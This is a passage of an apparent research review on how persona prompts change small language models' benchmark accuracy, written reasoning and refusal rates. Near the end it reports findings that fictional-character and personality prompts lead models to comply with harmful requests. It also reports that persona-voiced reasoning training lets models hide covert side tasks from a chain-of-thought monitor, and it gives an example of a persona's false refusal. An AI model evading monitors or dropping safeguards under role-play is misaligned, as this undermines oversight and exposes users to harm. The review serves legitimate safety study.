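| MedQA | Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 44.5 | 44.5 | 26.5 | 0.698 |
| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 0.776 |
| | Gemma 2 (2B) | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 0.888 |
| | Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 34.0 | 0.800 |
| MedMCQA | Phi-3 Mini | 52.0 | 49.5 | 37.5 | 0.730 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 0.774 |
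| | Gemma 2 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 40.5 | 0.851 |
| | Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 0.812 |
| PubMedQA | Phi-3 Mini | 42.5 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 0.830 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 0.807 |
| | Gemma 2 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 27.0 | 0.845 |
| | Mistral 7B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.825 |

Hariprasad concludes that role-play prompts consistently reduce accuracy. They scored below the plain instruction in 10 of the 12 rows, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 points across all 12. But role-play was Llama 3.2's best wording on PubMedQA, and many of the differences are small. With 200 questions, chance could produce a gap of about ten points between two independent sets of answers. Only three of the drops are larger than that, two in Phi-3 Mini and one in Mistral. A paired test could detect smaller differences, but Hariprasad used McNemar's test to compare models, not wordings. The medical-expert wording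 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, so having a medical role can't fully explain the role-play drop.

The reply format may explain more. The expert wording told the model to respond with only a letter, whereas the role-play wording ended with "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):" and did not restrict the format. In one example, Phi-3 Mini began "The correct answer is" and reached the token limit partway through naming the option. The reply still included the letter, but a slightly longer preamble would have pushed it past the limit.

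Across all five wordings, 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA replies (10.5%) contained no readable answer. If all 105 were replies to the role-play wording, and the model would otherwise have answered 44.5% of those questions correctly, it would have lost 47 correct answers. The actual loss compared with the plain instruction was 36. Unreadable replies could therefore explain the largest drop in the study without any change in medical reasoning, but Hariprasad doesn't give the number for each wording.

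Results from the fifth model, Meditron-7B, support the same conclusion. It had extra training on medical text but none in following instructions. On MedQA it scored 4.0% with the plain instruction and 29.5% with the role-play prompt. The role-play prompt presumably made it more likely to answer with a letter rather than better at medicine, since a model trained only to continue text is likely to put a letter after "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):".

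Hariprasad offers two other explanations but tests neither. Playing the physician may interfere with solving the problem, or persona instructions may fit poorly with the chat templates used in training. The second explanation seems doubtful, because a template puts the same control markers around the user's message whatever the message contains.

A small model's answer may be wrong even if it stays the same under a persona prompt. Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the four models on every test but had the lowest overall accuracy. On 77 of the 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer under all five wordings.

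### Expert roles with step-by-step reasoning

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) let models reason in writing and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The study tested 20 models, 11 of them small, on seven benchmarks. Its prompt told the model that it was an expert in some role and should use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". The study compared this prompt with the bare question and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step."

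In one version of the method, each open model picked its two most suitable roles from a list of eight, including mathematician, physician and polymath; in the other, it generated its own role. The researchers placed the role before the question, after it, or on both sides. They report that the method beat the stronger of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases, with gains of up to 44 percentage points.

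The largest gain was on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, where Gemma3-12B's score rose from 23.2% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 67.3% with a role. Guessing would score 20%, yet the same model solved about 85% of grade-school maths problems without a role. Its low baseline on AQuA-RAT is therefore probably because it failed to give its answers in a readable form, which the new prompt happened to fix.

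Small models gained much less. With a role from the list, the 11 models scored on average 2.4 points higher on AQuA-RAT than with step-by-step reasoning alone, and 1.1 points higher on GSM8K, the grade-school problems. Nine of the 11 improved on each test. Llama3.1-8B had the largest gain on AQuA-RAT, from 51.6% to 60.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76.4% to 70.9%. On both parts of RACE, a reading test built from school exams, all three 2-billion-parameter models did worse with a role.

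Even the small average gains may partly reflect how Khan and colleagues chose their results. They tested six prompts on each open model, placing two roles in three positions, and their main tables give only the best of the six scores. Suppose the six prompts are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points, which is about right for AQuA-RAT's 254 questions. The best of six independent scores would then exceed the true score by an average of 1.27 standard deviations, or 3.8 points. The actual prompts were tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it could still account for much of a 2.4-point gain. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests. Granite3.3-2B's improvement on GSM8K is more likely to be real, because its score rose from 69.5% to 73.6% on a test with 1,319 questions.

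The comparison changes both the role and the request for reasoning. In a smaller test with four small models, neither prompt included the reasoning phrase. Adding an expert role to the bare question changed algebra accuracy by between −1.2 and +3.2 points and raised trivia scores by 1.0 to 4.5 points. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense, the changes ranged from −13.8 to +19.6 points.

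Swings that large suggest that the scoring program misread some answers. Khan and colleagues' program takes the earliest text that looks like a valid answer, so if a model discusses option A and then chooses C, the program may record A. Gemma2-2B scored 77.2% on OpenBookQA when it answered directly and 26.8% when it reasoned step by step, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A few sentences of reasoning are unlikely to have erased nearly everything the model knew about elementary science.

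Khan and colleagues also tried roles with no obvious bearing on the questions. These are closer to a pirate than a mathematician is, although the prompts didn't demand immersion. The table gives algebra accuracy in percent for the four small models, all with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | No role | Best expert role | Politician | Comedian | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 51.97 | 55.51 | 31.50 | 40.55 | 3.94 |
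| Granite3.2-8B | 53.94 | 60.63 | 51.57 | 42.91 | 38.98 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 51.57 | 51.97 | 45.28 | 33.86 | 35.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.60 | 59.45 | 47.24 | 28.74 | 22.05 |

These drops are too large to dismiss as noise, and they are the best evidence here that an unsuitable character can hurt a small model's answers. As a poet, Gemma2-9B scored 3.94% where random guessing would score 20%, so most of its responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. It may have solved the problems in verse or not solved them, and the scores don't show which. The larger GPT-4o-mini also fell, from 78.7% as an expert to 20.1% as a poet, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

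Milder changes of wording did less harm to accuracy on algebra problems. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the four small models' accuracy on AQuA-RAT by 2.4 to 5.0 points. Removing "expert" raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by about 3 points and lowered the other three models' accuracy by 2 to 5.

The studies by Hariprasad and by Khan and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three models appear in both, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. In one study, Mistral 7B lost 11.5 points on medical licensing questions when prompted as a physician. In the other, its best expert role lowered its scores on OpenBookQA and trivia by 7 points each compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, while its algebra score rose by 4. A role seems to have hurt this model on factual questions in both experiments. Most of the remaining difference could come from the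 design, since one study used a single role-play wording and a ten-token limit, while the other allowed long answers and picked the best of several prompts.

### Which tasks suffer

Hu and colleagues compared tasks directly using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with a larger model grading the responses from 1 to 10. An expert persona matched to the category lowered the maths and coding scores of all three instruction-trained models in their main results. Scores for reasoning, data extraction and science rose in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B's scores fell in all eight categories, including writing and role-play.

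Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen instruction-following at the expense of abilities from pre-training. This fits the maths and coding results, but fits the reasoning results less well. They list reasoning among the abilities at risk, yet its scores rose, which they attribute to better formatting. If they are right, the judge may have given higher scores for tidier layout even though the reasoning itself did not improve.

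They found a more uniform loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. This is the test they scored from the probabilities of the answer letters, with no written reasoning. The averages below are in percent:

| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Mean of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
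| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Llama's 22-point drop depends heavily on one subject group. Its score on social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The "expert" persona for social sciences was a helpful assistant, which Hu and colleagues also used for a group of miscellaneous subjects, where Llama still scored 68.0%. The prompt is more likely to have shifted the probabilities of the answer letters, for some reason unrelated to what the model knew, than to have destroyed its knowledge of sociology while leaving most other knowledge intact.

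Luz de Araujo and colleagues found very different results when they let models generate answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and four other small models on 27 tasks, including a harder version of MMLU. A persona with expertise in the right field made no significant difference on 70% to 92% of tasks, depending on the model. It helped on 7% to 18% and hurt on at most 11%. The different scoring methods could plausibly explain the conflict. A model with an expert persona may tend to start with a sentence of explanation, which moves probability away from the bare letters even if the model would eventually choose the right one.

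The effect of a persona still depends on the task when models generate their answers. Across the models tested, expert personas tended to help or make no difference on history questions, and to hurt or make no difference on physics and engineering questions. A division between recalled knowledge and reasoning doesn't fully explain this pattern, since history exams also require plenty of recall.

### Persona or just a long prompt?

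R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, responded to personas differently from the other models. On MT-Bench's reasoning questions, a matched expert persona raised R1-Llama's score from 5.35 to 6.35 and R1-Qwen's from 5.75 to 6.70. The average over all 12 personas was 6.24 for R1-Llama and 6.28 for R1-Qwen, so most of the gain didn't depend on matching the expert to the question. Coding scores followed the same pattern.

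Hu and colleagues infer that any long, structured text before the question triggers the reasoning habits that these models learned in training. That could be true, but every prompt in the comparison was a persona, so testing the idea would require neutral text of the same length, such as the paragraph about tides in the five-condition design. The matched persona also lowered R1-Qwen's maths score from 8.25 to 7.55, although maths calls for long reasoning too. These figures are imprecise because each category had only ten questions. R1-Qwen's baseline coding score of 5.10, for example, has a reported uncertainty of ±1.2.

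Very short additions can matter as well. The irrelevant details that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested were 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favourite colours. They measured robustness as the difference between the worst of these personas and no persona:

robustness = minimum over irrelevant personas of (accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it)

Among the small models, the worst name significantly reduced accuracy on between 14% of tasks (Gemma-2-2B) and 59% (Llama-3.1-8B), where a perfectly robust model would score zero. Because this measure picks the worst of 12 prompts, even random variation will make a model look fragile. Khan and colleagues' tables have the opposite bias, since they picked the best of six. But in a separate regression that didn't select the worst case, names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. So if a pirate persona lowers a small model's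 accuracy by three points, a name such as Gustavo may lower it at least as much.

### Larger models and ignorant characters

Large models also show little benefit from expert personas. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, on 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions from the harder version of MMLU. They ran each question 25 times under each prompt. No expert persona reliably improved any model on the science questions. On the MMLU questions, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with five expert personas, gaining 8.9 points with an engineering expert.

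Even the baseline had some persona, because the system prompt in every condition called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore tested only whether an expert role added anything to that description, and the null result doesn't prove that praising the model's intelligence has no effect.

Personas with little knowledge lowered accuracy more. On the science questions, o4-mini scored worse when prompted to act as a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. However, a model that gives wrong answers as a toddler may be following the persona correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes declined questions outside its assigned expertise, which can lower accuracy without any reasoning error.

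Small models seem worse at pretending to know less than they do. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose with the persona's education, from uneducated to graduate level. It often did in the larger Llama and Gemma models, but the small ones usually showed no significant relationship. A small model's drop in accuracy under an uneducated persona is therefore harder to explain as faithful role-play.

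### Combining persona and neutral answers

If a persona corrects some answers and spoils others, a system could generate one answer with the persona and one without, then choose between them. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without a persona and 45 right as a pirate, with 35 right both ways. At least one answer is right on 60 questions, so a perfect selector would score 60. Choosing at random would score 47.5 on average, which is worse than always using the answer without the persona. Only one answer is right on 25 questions, and on 15 of those it is the one without the persona. The selector must therefore choose correctly on more than 15 of the 25 to score above 50.

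Hu and colleagues built a related system called PRISM. The model wrote answers with and without an expert persona, then compared them twice, swapping their order the second time. The persona's answer won only if the model chose it both times. The researchers used these results to train an add-on that imitates the winning answers and a gate that switches the add-on off when it is unlikely to help.

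With PRISM, Mistral-7B averaged 8.99 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.74 for the original model and 7.16 with matched expert prompts, and its MMLU score stayed at 59.8%. The gate accounts for only part of the MT-Bench gain, because an add-on without one reached 8.90. On maths, Mistral rose from 9.05 to 9.25, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.50 to 8.25. For the two R1-trained models, the gate sent more than 97% of questions to the original model, so the persona could affect fewer than 3% of answers.

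In a version that needs no training, the model answers normally and then revises its answer in character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried this, hoping the first answer would anchor the revision, but small models often made their answers worse when they revised them.

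## Effects on the written reasoning itself

Apart from its effects on accuracy, a persona could change a model's written reasoning in four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Change in the written reasoning | Evidence from small models given a persona |
|---|---|
| It disappears | A single example at 8 billion parameters |
| It gets shorter | No direct measurement, and expert roles tend to lengthen answers |
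| It takes on the character's voice | Examples at 8 billion parameters, all after further training |
| It stays long but stops affecting the answer | One indirect result at 8 billion parameters |

The obvious experiment would compare the thinking traces of a model such as Qwen3-8B with and without a strong persona. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the evidence comes from studies of other questions.

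### Missing and shortened reasoning

In an example from *PerMix-RLVR*, the system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B that it was a kindergartener who had just learned their numbers. The user asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), with a step-by-step rationale. The model replied that it didn't know what that meant because its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, and it offered to help with something else. Here the persona removed the written reasoning entirely and added a false refusal.

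One illustrative example can't show how often this happens, but this behavior can't be the usual response to a persona. The same model averaged 42.5% across 16 personas on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and scored 28.6% with its worst persona. To score that high, it probably had to work out most of the problems it got right.

Some personas also ask for less effort. One of the 16 was "dumb and lazy" and gave answers "without much effort or detail". Llama-3.3-70B had its lowest accuracy with this persona, 67.5%, compared with 72.6% with its best persona. If the model's reasoning also got shorter, it was following instructions.

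Expert roles seem to have the opposite effect on length. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions, with and without expert roles such as cardiologist or corporate lawyer. The role prompts contained no request to reason step by step. When a retrieval system matched a role to each question, the answers were substantially longer than without a role, though the paper gives no figures for this. A judge model rated answers from the better of two retrieval systems higher for depth (3.92 against 3.64 on a five-point scale) and lower for clarity (4.55 against 4.90), while accuracy hardly changed.

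This is evidence against simple suppression, in which any persona makes a model write less, and it fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that Mistral-7B became wordier when given a mathematician persona. But it is weak evidence about deliberation, because Xiao and colleagues found that the longer answers often added caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations, which a model can produce without deliberating. They also studied final answers from a single commercial model. The result may not extend to personas such as a gruff sea captain, whom people expect to talk less than an expert.

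### When reasoning spoils the role-play

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested whether reasoning helps models play characters. Seventeen models, 11 of them small, completed six role-play benchmarks twice, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step first. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on the other two.

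To find out why, the researchers examined cases in which reasoning had made Qwen2.5-7B do worse, sampling 50 per benchmark. They identified two causes. In attention diversion, the model has to reason and play the role at once, so it focuses less on the role. In style drift, the formal, orderly manner of the reasoning carries over into the character's speech. They illustrate the problem with GPT-4 Turbo playing Jack Sparrow, who hears that his boat has been stolen. Without reasoning, he insists that it is only "temporarily misplaced". With reasoning, he says he'll just steal her back. (The second reply isn't obviously worse.)

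The scores are mixed even for Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning raised its score from 21.2 to 25.8 on one English part of RoleBench, which measures word overlap with reference replies, but lowered its accuracy from 56.4% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice test about characters' motives. Attention diversion could explain that drop, or the scoring program may have misread some of the longer replies. Style drift can't explain it, because choosing an option requires no particular style.

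Feng and colleagues kept the character in place, switched the reasoning on and off, and scored the role-play. This tests how reasoning affects role-play, so it can't show that a persona harms reasoning. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep the problem in place, switch the character on and off, and score the reasoning. The results could easily differ. For example, someone who puts on an accent while playing chess may let the accent slip during a difficult position and still play as well as ever.

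Attention diversion could plausibly harm both reasoning and role-play, since a model doing both at once may do each worse. Style drift is harder to reconcile with the idea that personas suppress reasoning, because it implies that the model's usual reasoning habits survived the persona prompt and weakened its portrayal of the character.

### Reasoning in the character's voice

A small model can learn to reason in character. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B in two stages. In the first, Llama learned to imitate reasoning traces that another model had written while following instructions about the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motivation. In the second, it learned from pairs of traces to prefer factual reasoning in analytical scenes and reasoning from the character's knowledge in more vivid ones. It averaged 3.69 on CharacterBench,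 which rates role-play on 13 measures, compared with 3.57 for a version trained on ordinary traces.

The researchers introduced this training because reasoning models tend to write formal, structured traces even when playing a character. That suggests a persona prompt alone may not change the trace's voice much. Both benchmarks score role-play, so the gain doesn't show whether reasoning in character makes a model worse at solving problems.

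Tang and colleagues also took the version trained on ordinary traces and changed how much it thought before replying. The results bear on whether the reasoning affected the answer:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Average score | Consistency with the character's attributes | Moral stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 3.19 | 3.64 | 4.37 |
| Trained with ordinary traces | 3.57 | 4.14 | 4.78 |
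| Same model, thinking removed | 3.49 | 4.06 | 4.73 |
| Same model, short fixed trace | 3.51 | 4.17 | 4.79 |
| Same model, thinking prolonged | 3.05 | 2.58 | 4.96 |

Training with reasoning traces raised the average score by 0.38, and 0.30 of that gain remained when the model wrote no trace. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training, not from the reasoning the model wrote before each reply. This is the closest evidence so far that a small model in character writes reasoning it doesn't need, but it is indirect. Similar averages can hide large changes in individual replies, and the scores are for role-play, where reasoning may matter less than in maths.

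The researchers prolonged the model's thinking by replacing the marker that ends it with phrases such as "wait". The model then became much worse at staying in character and slightly more stable in its morals. Long reasoning may bring back the default assistant persona, which would matter for refusal, but the moral scores were already high and rose only a little.

A direct test would insert text into the reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and two larger models, but without personas. A test with personas would also need a no-persona baseline, because the reasoning of very small models can be unconnected to their answers even without a persona. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that models of up to 1.5 billion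 parameters often failed to consider the viewpoint of the person they were asked about, even when they answered correctly.

### Training that rewards only the answer

How a model learned to reason may determine how much a persona can disturb its reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, regardless of the reasoning. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

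*PerMix-RLVR* describes this training as a filter on styles. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it reasons like a textbook and 20% of the time when it reasons in verse. Most of the rewarded solutions will be in the textbook style, so that style becomes more common even though the program never checks for style. Personas should then reduce accuracy less, but the model should also sound less like the characters it is asked to play.

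The researchers derive a formula for the ideal case in which personas are present during training. If the model starts with accuracy *μ* under some persona, training raises it to:

accuracy after training = *kμ* / (*kμ* + 1 − *μ*)

Here *k* is a number greater than 1 that grows as the penalty for drifting weakens. With *k* = 9, a persona that starts at 30% accuracy rises to 79%, and one that starts at 60% rises to 93%. The weaker persona gains more, so its accuracy rises from half of the stronger one's to 85% of it.

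That ratio is how the researchers measure robustness. Their persona stability score divides a model's lowest accuracy under any of the 16 personas by its highest, so a score of 1 means that the choice of persona made no difference. They tested published models on MATH500:

| Family | Model size and persona stability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.88; 1.7B: 0.97; 4B: 0.97; 8B: 0.96; 32B: 0.97 |
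| Llama 3 | 1B: 0.50; 8B: 0.71; 70B: 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.50; 4B: 0.70; 12B: 0.87; 27B: 0.92 |

Size clearly matters in the Llama and Gemma families, where the best persona gave the 1-billion-parameter models about twice the accuracy of the worst. Qwen3 was stable at every size. Better maths ability doesn't fully explain this, since Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored in the mid-40s with many personas. The small Qwen3 models learned by distillation, so their stability isn't a direct effect of verifiable rewards, and the families differ in many other ways. On AIME2024, a much harder contest, both 1-billion-parameter models had a stability score of 0 because each solved no problems with at least one persona. This ratio is not very informative when a model can solve hardly any of the problems.

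The researchers then ran a controlled comparison, training copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same grade-school maths problems in different ways. In the method that gives the paper its name, each problem came with one of 25 personas, including a poet, a detective and Harry Potter, while the reward still depended only on the answer. The tests used different personas. The first four columns of figures are for MATH500, and the last two are judge models' ratings on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark:

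| Training | Worst persona (%) | Best persona (%) | Mean (%) | Stability | Keeps its identity | Speaks in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 0.62 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 0.81 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Verifiable rewards | 34.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 0.68 | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| Verifiable rewards with personas | 41.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 0.82 | 3.41 | 2.44 |

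Training with verifiable rewards alone made the model more accurate and its speech less like the character's, as the filter predicts. Adding personas to the training restored the character's way of speaking and raised accuracy under the worst persona by another seven points, but mean accuracy hardly changed. Training the model to imitate worked solutions also made it more stable, but only by lowering its best scores, so higher stability isn't always an improvement. Comparisons between the two experiments need some caution because the untrained Llama-3.1-8B had a stability score of 0.71 in the first and 0.62 in the second.

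In the kindergartener problem, for example, the reasoning returned in the child's voice after both ordinary reward training and training with personas. After ordinary reward training, the model again began by writing that it didn't know what the question meant, but then it counted along a number line and reached √117, which is the right distance but not in its simplest form. The model trained with personas wrote that it had asked a friend how to simplify the root, and arrived at 3√13.

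Another copy had learned by imitating answers that Qwen3-32B wrote in character. It miscalculated 36 + 81 as 111, then wrote "wait" over and over without finishing. This response would rank as the most deliberate of the group by a count of reflection words, although it was the least useful.

The filter theory assumes that a persona affects reasoning only through style. The researchers acknowledge that style and reasoning are probably more entangled in practice. Their first example supports this, because when the model plays a kindergartener who won't attempt the problem, the content of its reasoning changes as well as the tone.

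### Reasoning that reveals less

Training a model to reason in many voices may also teach it to control what it writes down. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b and the larger Kimi-K2.6. The researchers took 15,000 maths problems that gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the reasoning in the voices of various personas, keeping the final answers. They then trained the models on the rewritten reasoning. The data contained no malicious personas and no examples of hiding anything.

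The researchers compared the trained models with the originals on tasks that came with a covert side task, such as a coding problem to be solved alongside a maths question. GPT-5.5 read the reasoning and judged whether it contained evidence of the side task. The score is:

monitorability = share of completed side tasks detected × share of ordinary runs correctly cleared

If the monitor detects 72% of the side tasks and clears 95% of the ordinary runs, the score is 0.68. The trained gpt-oss-20b also averaged 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the original model. When prompted to hide the side task, the trained model averaged 0.22.

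The trained model also wrote shorter reasoning, but the gap remained between traces of similar length. The gap was 0.07 on side tasks that the model could not do without written reasoning, and 0.16 on those it could. Asking the model to be open about its reasoning recovered much of the loss.

Here, something affected the model's behaviour and the reasoning left it out, which is different from reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Researchers have used a judge to look for recalled safety policies in the reasoning of 32-billion-parameter models. If a persona caused similar omissions in a small model, such a judge could find fewer policies even though the model had taken them into account. For now this is only a possibility. Both models with persona-voiced reasoning had been trained on it, not just prompted with a persona, and both are larger than the small models considered here. The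 original gpt-oss-20b changed its reasoning relatively little even when told to hide something, so a persona prompt might not change it much either.

### When less reasoning helps

If a persona did make a small model reason less, the effect on its answers would depend on how useful the reasoning was. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with and without a comment asking them to think step by step. The comment lowered the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model by 15.2 points, from 64.6% to 49.4%. The changes at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, −0.6 and +2.4 points respectively, were not statistically significant.

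Part of the loss came from a 512-token limit on responses. The comment increased the small model's average response length from 227 to 339 tokens and the share of truncated responses from 1.2% to 9.1%, and none of the truncated programs worked. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncation explains about a third of the drop. Among responses that weren't truncated, success still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%, so the reasoning seems to have made the code itself worse.

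The effect isn't universal among small models. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, also instruction-tuned, lost only 1.8 points, which could be chance. The Qwen model lost less on two other problem sets, and the version without instruction tuning gained 13.4 points on HumanEval. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that the instruction-tuned Qwen model learned to treat the comment as a request for explanatory prose, which then competes with the code.

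On 82 HumanEval problems, half of the benchmark, the small Qwen model solved 46 with the comment "As an expert Python programmer", 39 with no comment and 28 with a request to think step by step. The expert comment was the best of 12 on a small test, so its lead over no comment may be luck. On a second benchmark, it made almost no difference. Still, if a persona stopped this model from reasoning before it wrote code, its accuracy could well go up.

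## When persona prompts lower refusal and when they raise it

Persona prompts can make a small model help with harmful requests it would normally decline, or decline harmless requests it would normally answer. Which of these happens depends mostly on the kind of person the prompt describes, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

### Personality and unsafe answers

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on small models. They wrote 25 system prompts of about 50 words each, based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten prompts set a single trait high or low, ten combined several traits, four described manipulative or callous characters such as a narcissist, and one was neutral.

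Under each prompt, the models answered about 380 harmful requests in eight domains: medicine, finance and law, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination and manipulation. A classifier called Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the unsafe-response rate in percent for some of the personas:

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3 | 2.8 |
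| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Low neuroticism | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 40.5 |
| High neuroticism | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Narcissism | 35.0 | 41.7 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 35.2 |
| Mean of the 24 other than neutral | 17.3 | 25.2 |

Across the 24 personas, the rate ranged from 2.7% to 41.4% on Llama and from 5.0% to 41.7% on Qwen, so the means describe few personas well. Seven personas stayed below 6% on Llama, and 13 were above 30% on Qwen.

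Playing a character is not enough by itself to weaken Llama's refusals, since the agreeable persona's rate of 2.7% is about the same as the neutral prompt's 3.3%. On Qwen, all 24 personas had higher rates than the neutral prompt, so having a human personality may matter a little in itself. Li and colleagues sometimes describe the neutral prompt as a baseline without a persona, but it is also a kind of persona. It calls the model "a helpful AI assistant", whereas the sample prompts for the other personas begin by calling it a person. The baseline is therefore close to the default assistant, and the comparison changes both the personality and what the model is supposed to be.

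The persona with the worst result on Llama was careless and impulsive, not malicious. When a user asked how to get away with plagiarism, it wondered why anyone would want to do that, then gave some tips. The conscientious and cooperative persona said it couldn't help and offered to help with something else, much as the default assistant would. Both replies are reasonable portrayals, which fits the argument by Marks and colleagues that a model writes what the character would say. A careless person might well answer without considering the consequences.

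Traits don't fully explain the differences between personas. The Machiavellian and the narcissist had identical trait profiles and differed in how their prompts framed the character, yet the narcissist's rate was higher by 11.5 points on Llama and 9.7 on Qwen. Calm Authority, a persona that combined high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism, reached 37.2% on Qwen, although none of those traits alone produced a rate above 10.2%. Either the traits combine in a way that the single-trait results can't predict, or something else in the wording mattered. Li and colleagues tested only one system prompt per persona, so their results don't show which explanation is right. They ran each prompt three times with random sampling switched off, so the repeats mainly confirm that the model gives the same answer to the same prompt.

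The two models also failed most often on different subjects. Averaged over all 25 personas, Llama gave unsafe answers most often about misinformation (25.2%) and cybersecurity (24.6%), and fairly rarely about violence (12.8%). Qwen did so most often about violence (46.2%), compared with 13.5% for misinformation. An experimenter who tested only requests about violence would conclude that personas barely affect Llama and badly affect Qwen.

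Li and colleagues made some of these personas safer by adding five harmless example exchanges, written in character, before the request. The average rate fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama, but only from 25.2% to 22.5% on Qwen. Neutral examples on Llama gave a rate of 2.8%, and they concluded that harmless examples have a protective effect of their own. But this control probably didn't remove the personas completely. If it had, the prompts would have been identical and the rates nearly equal, yet the rate was 9.1% in runs assigned to the careless persona and 0.6% in those assigned to the agreeable one.

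(These results apply only to prompts. Steering Llama's activations towards the same traits produced a very different ranking.)

### Unsafe responses and refusals

Some safe responses aren't refusals. For example, a model asked for a fake news story might explain why the story is false. A 14-point rise in the unsafe-response rate therefore doesn't mean that refusals fell by 14 points, and the neutral persona's refusal rate on Llama may be lower than its safe-response rate of 96.7%.

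The classifier also labelled some refusals unsafe, which might happen when, for instance, a hostile character refuses with a threat. Li and colleagues report that 38% of the responses labelled unsafe in the violence domain were refusals. That figure is for the whole study, not for each model. If it held for Qwen3.5-9B, refusals would account for 17.6 points of its 46.2% unsafe rate on violence, and only 28.6% of its responses would be both compliant and labelled unsafe.

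In cybersecurity and misinformation, by contrast, 65% to 70% of the unsafe responses opened with a disclaimer and then complied, so counting disclaimers as refusals would miss most of the unsafe responses in those categories. As a human check, three people labelled 100 responses and mostly agreed with one another. Their agreement rate doesn't compare their labels with Llama Guard's, so it doesn't show how often the classifier was wrong.

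### Fictional characters

In an informal 2026 test, simple prompts to answer as a fictional character affected Mistral's recent small models much more than their competitors. Ministral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters often stopped refusing when given these prompts. Without a character, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 77% of harmful requests and had an average harm score of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. With characters, the Mistral models scored between 0.45 and 0.51, while five models from other developers, with 8 to about 26 billion parameters, averaged about 0.04.

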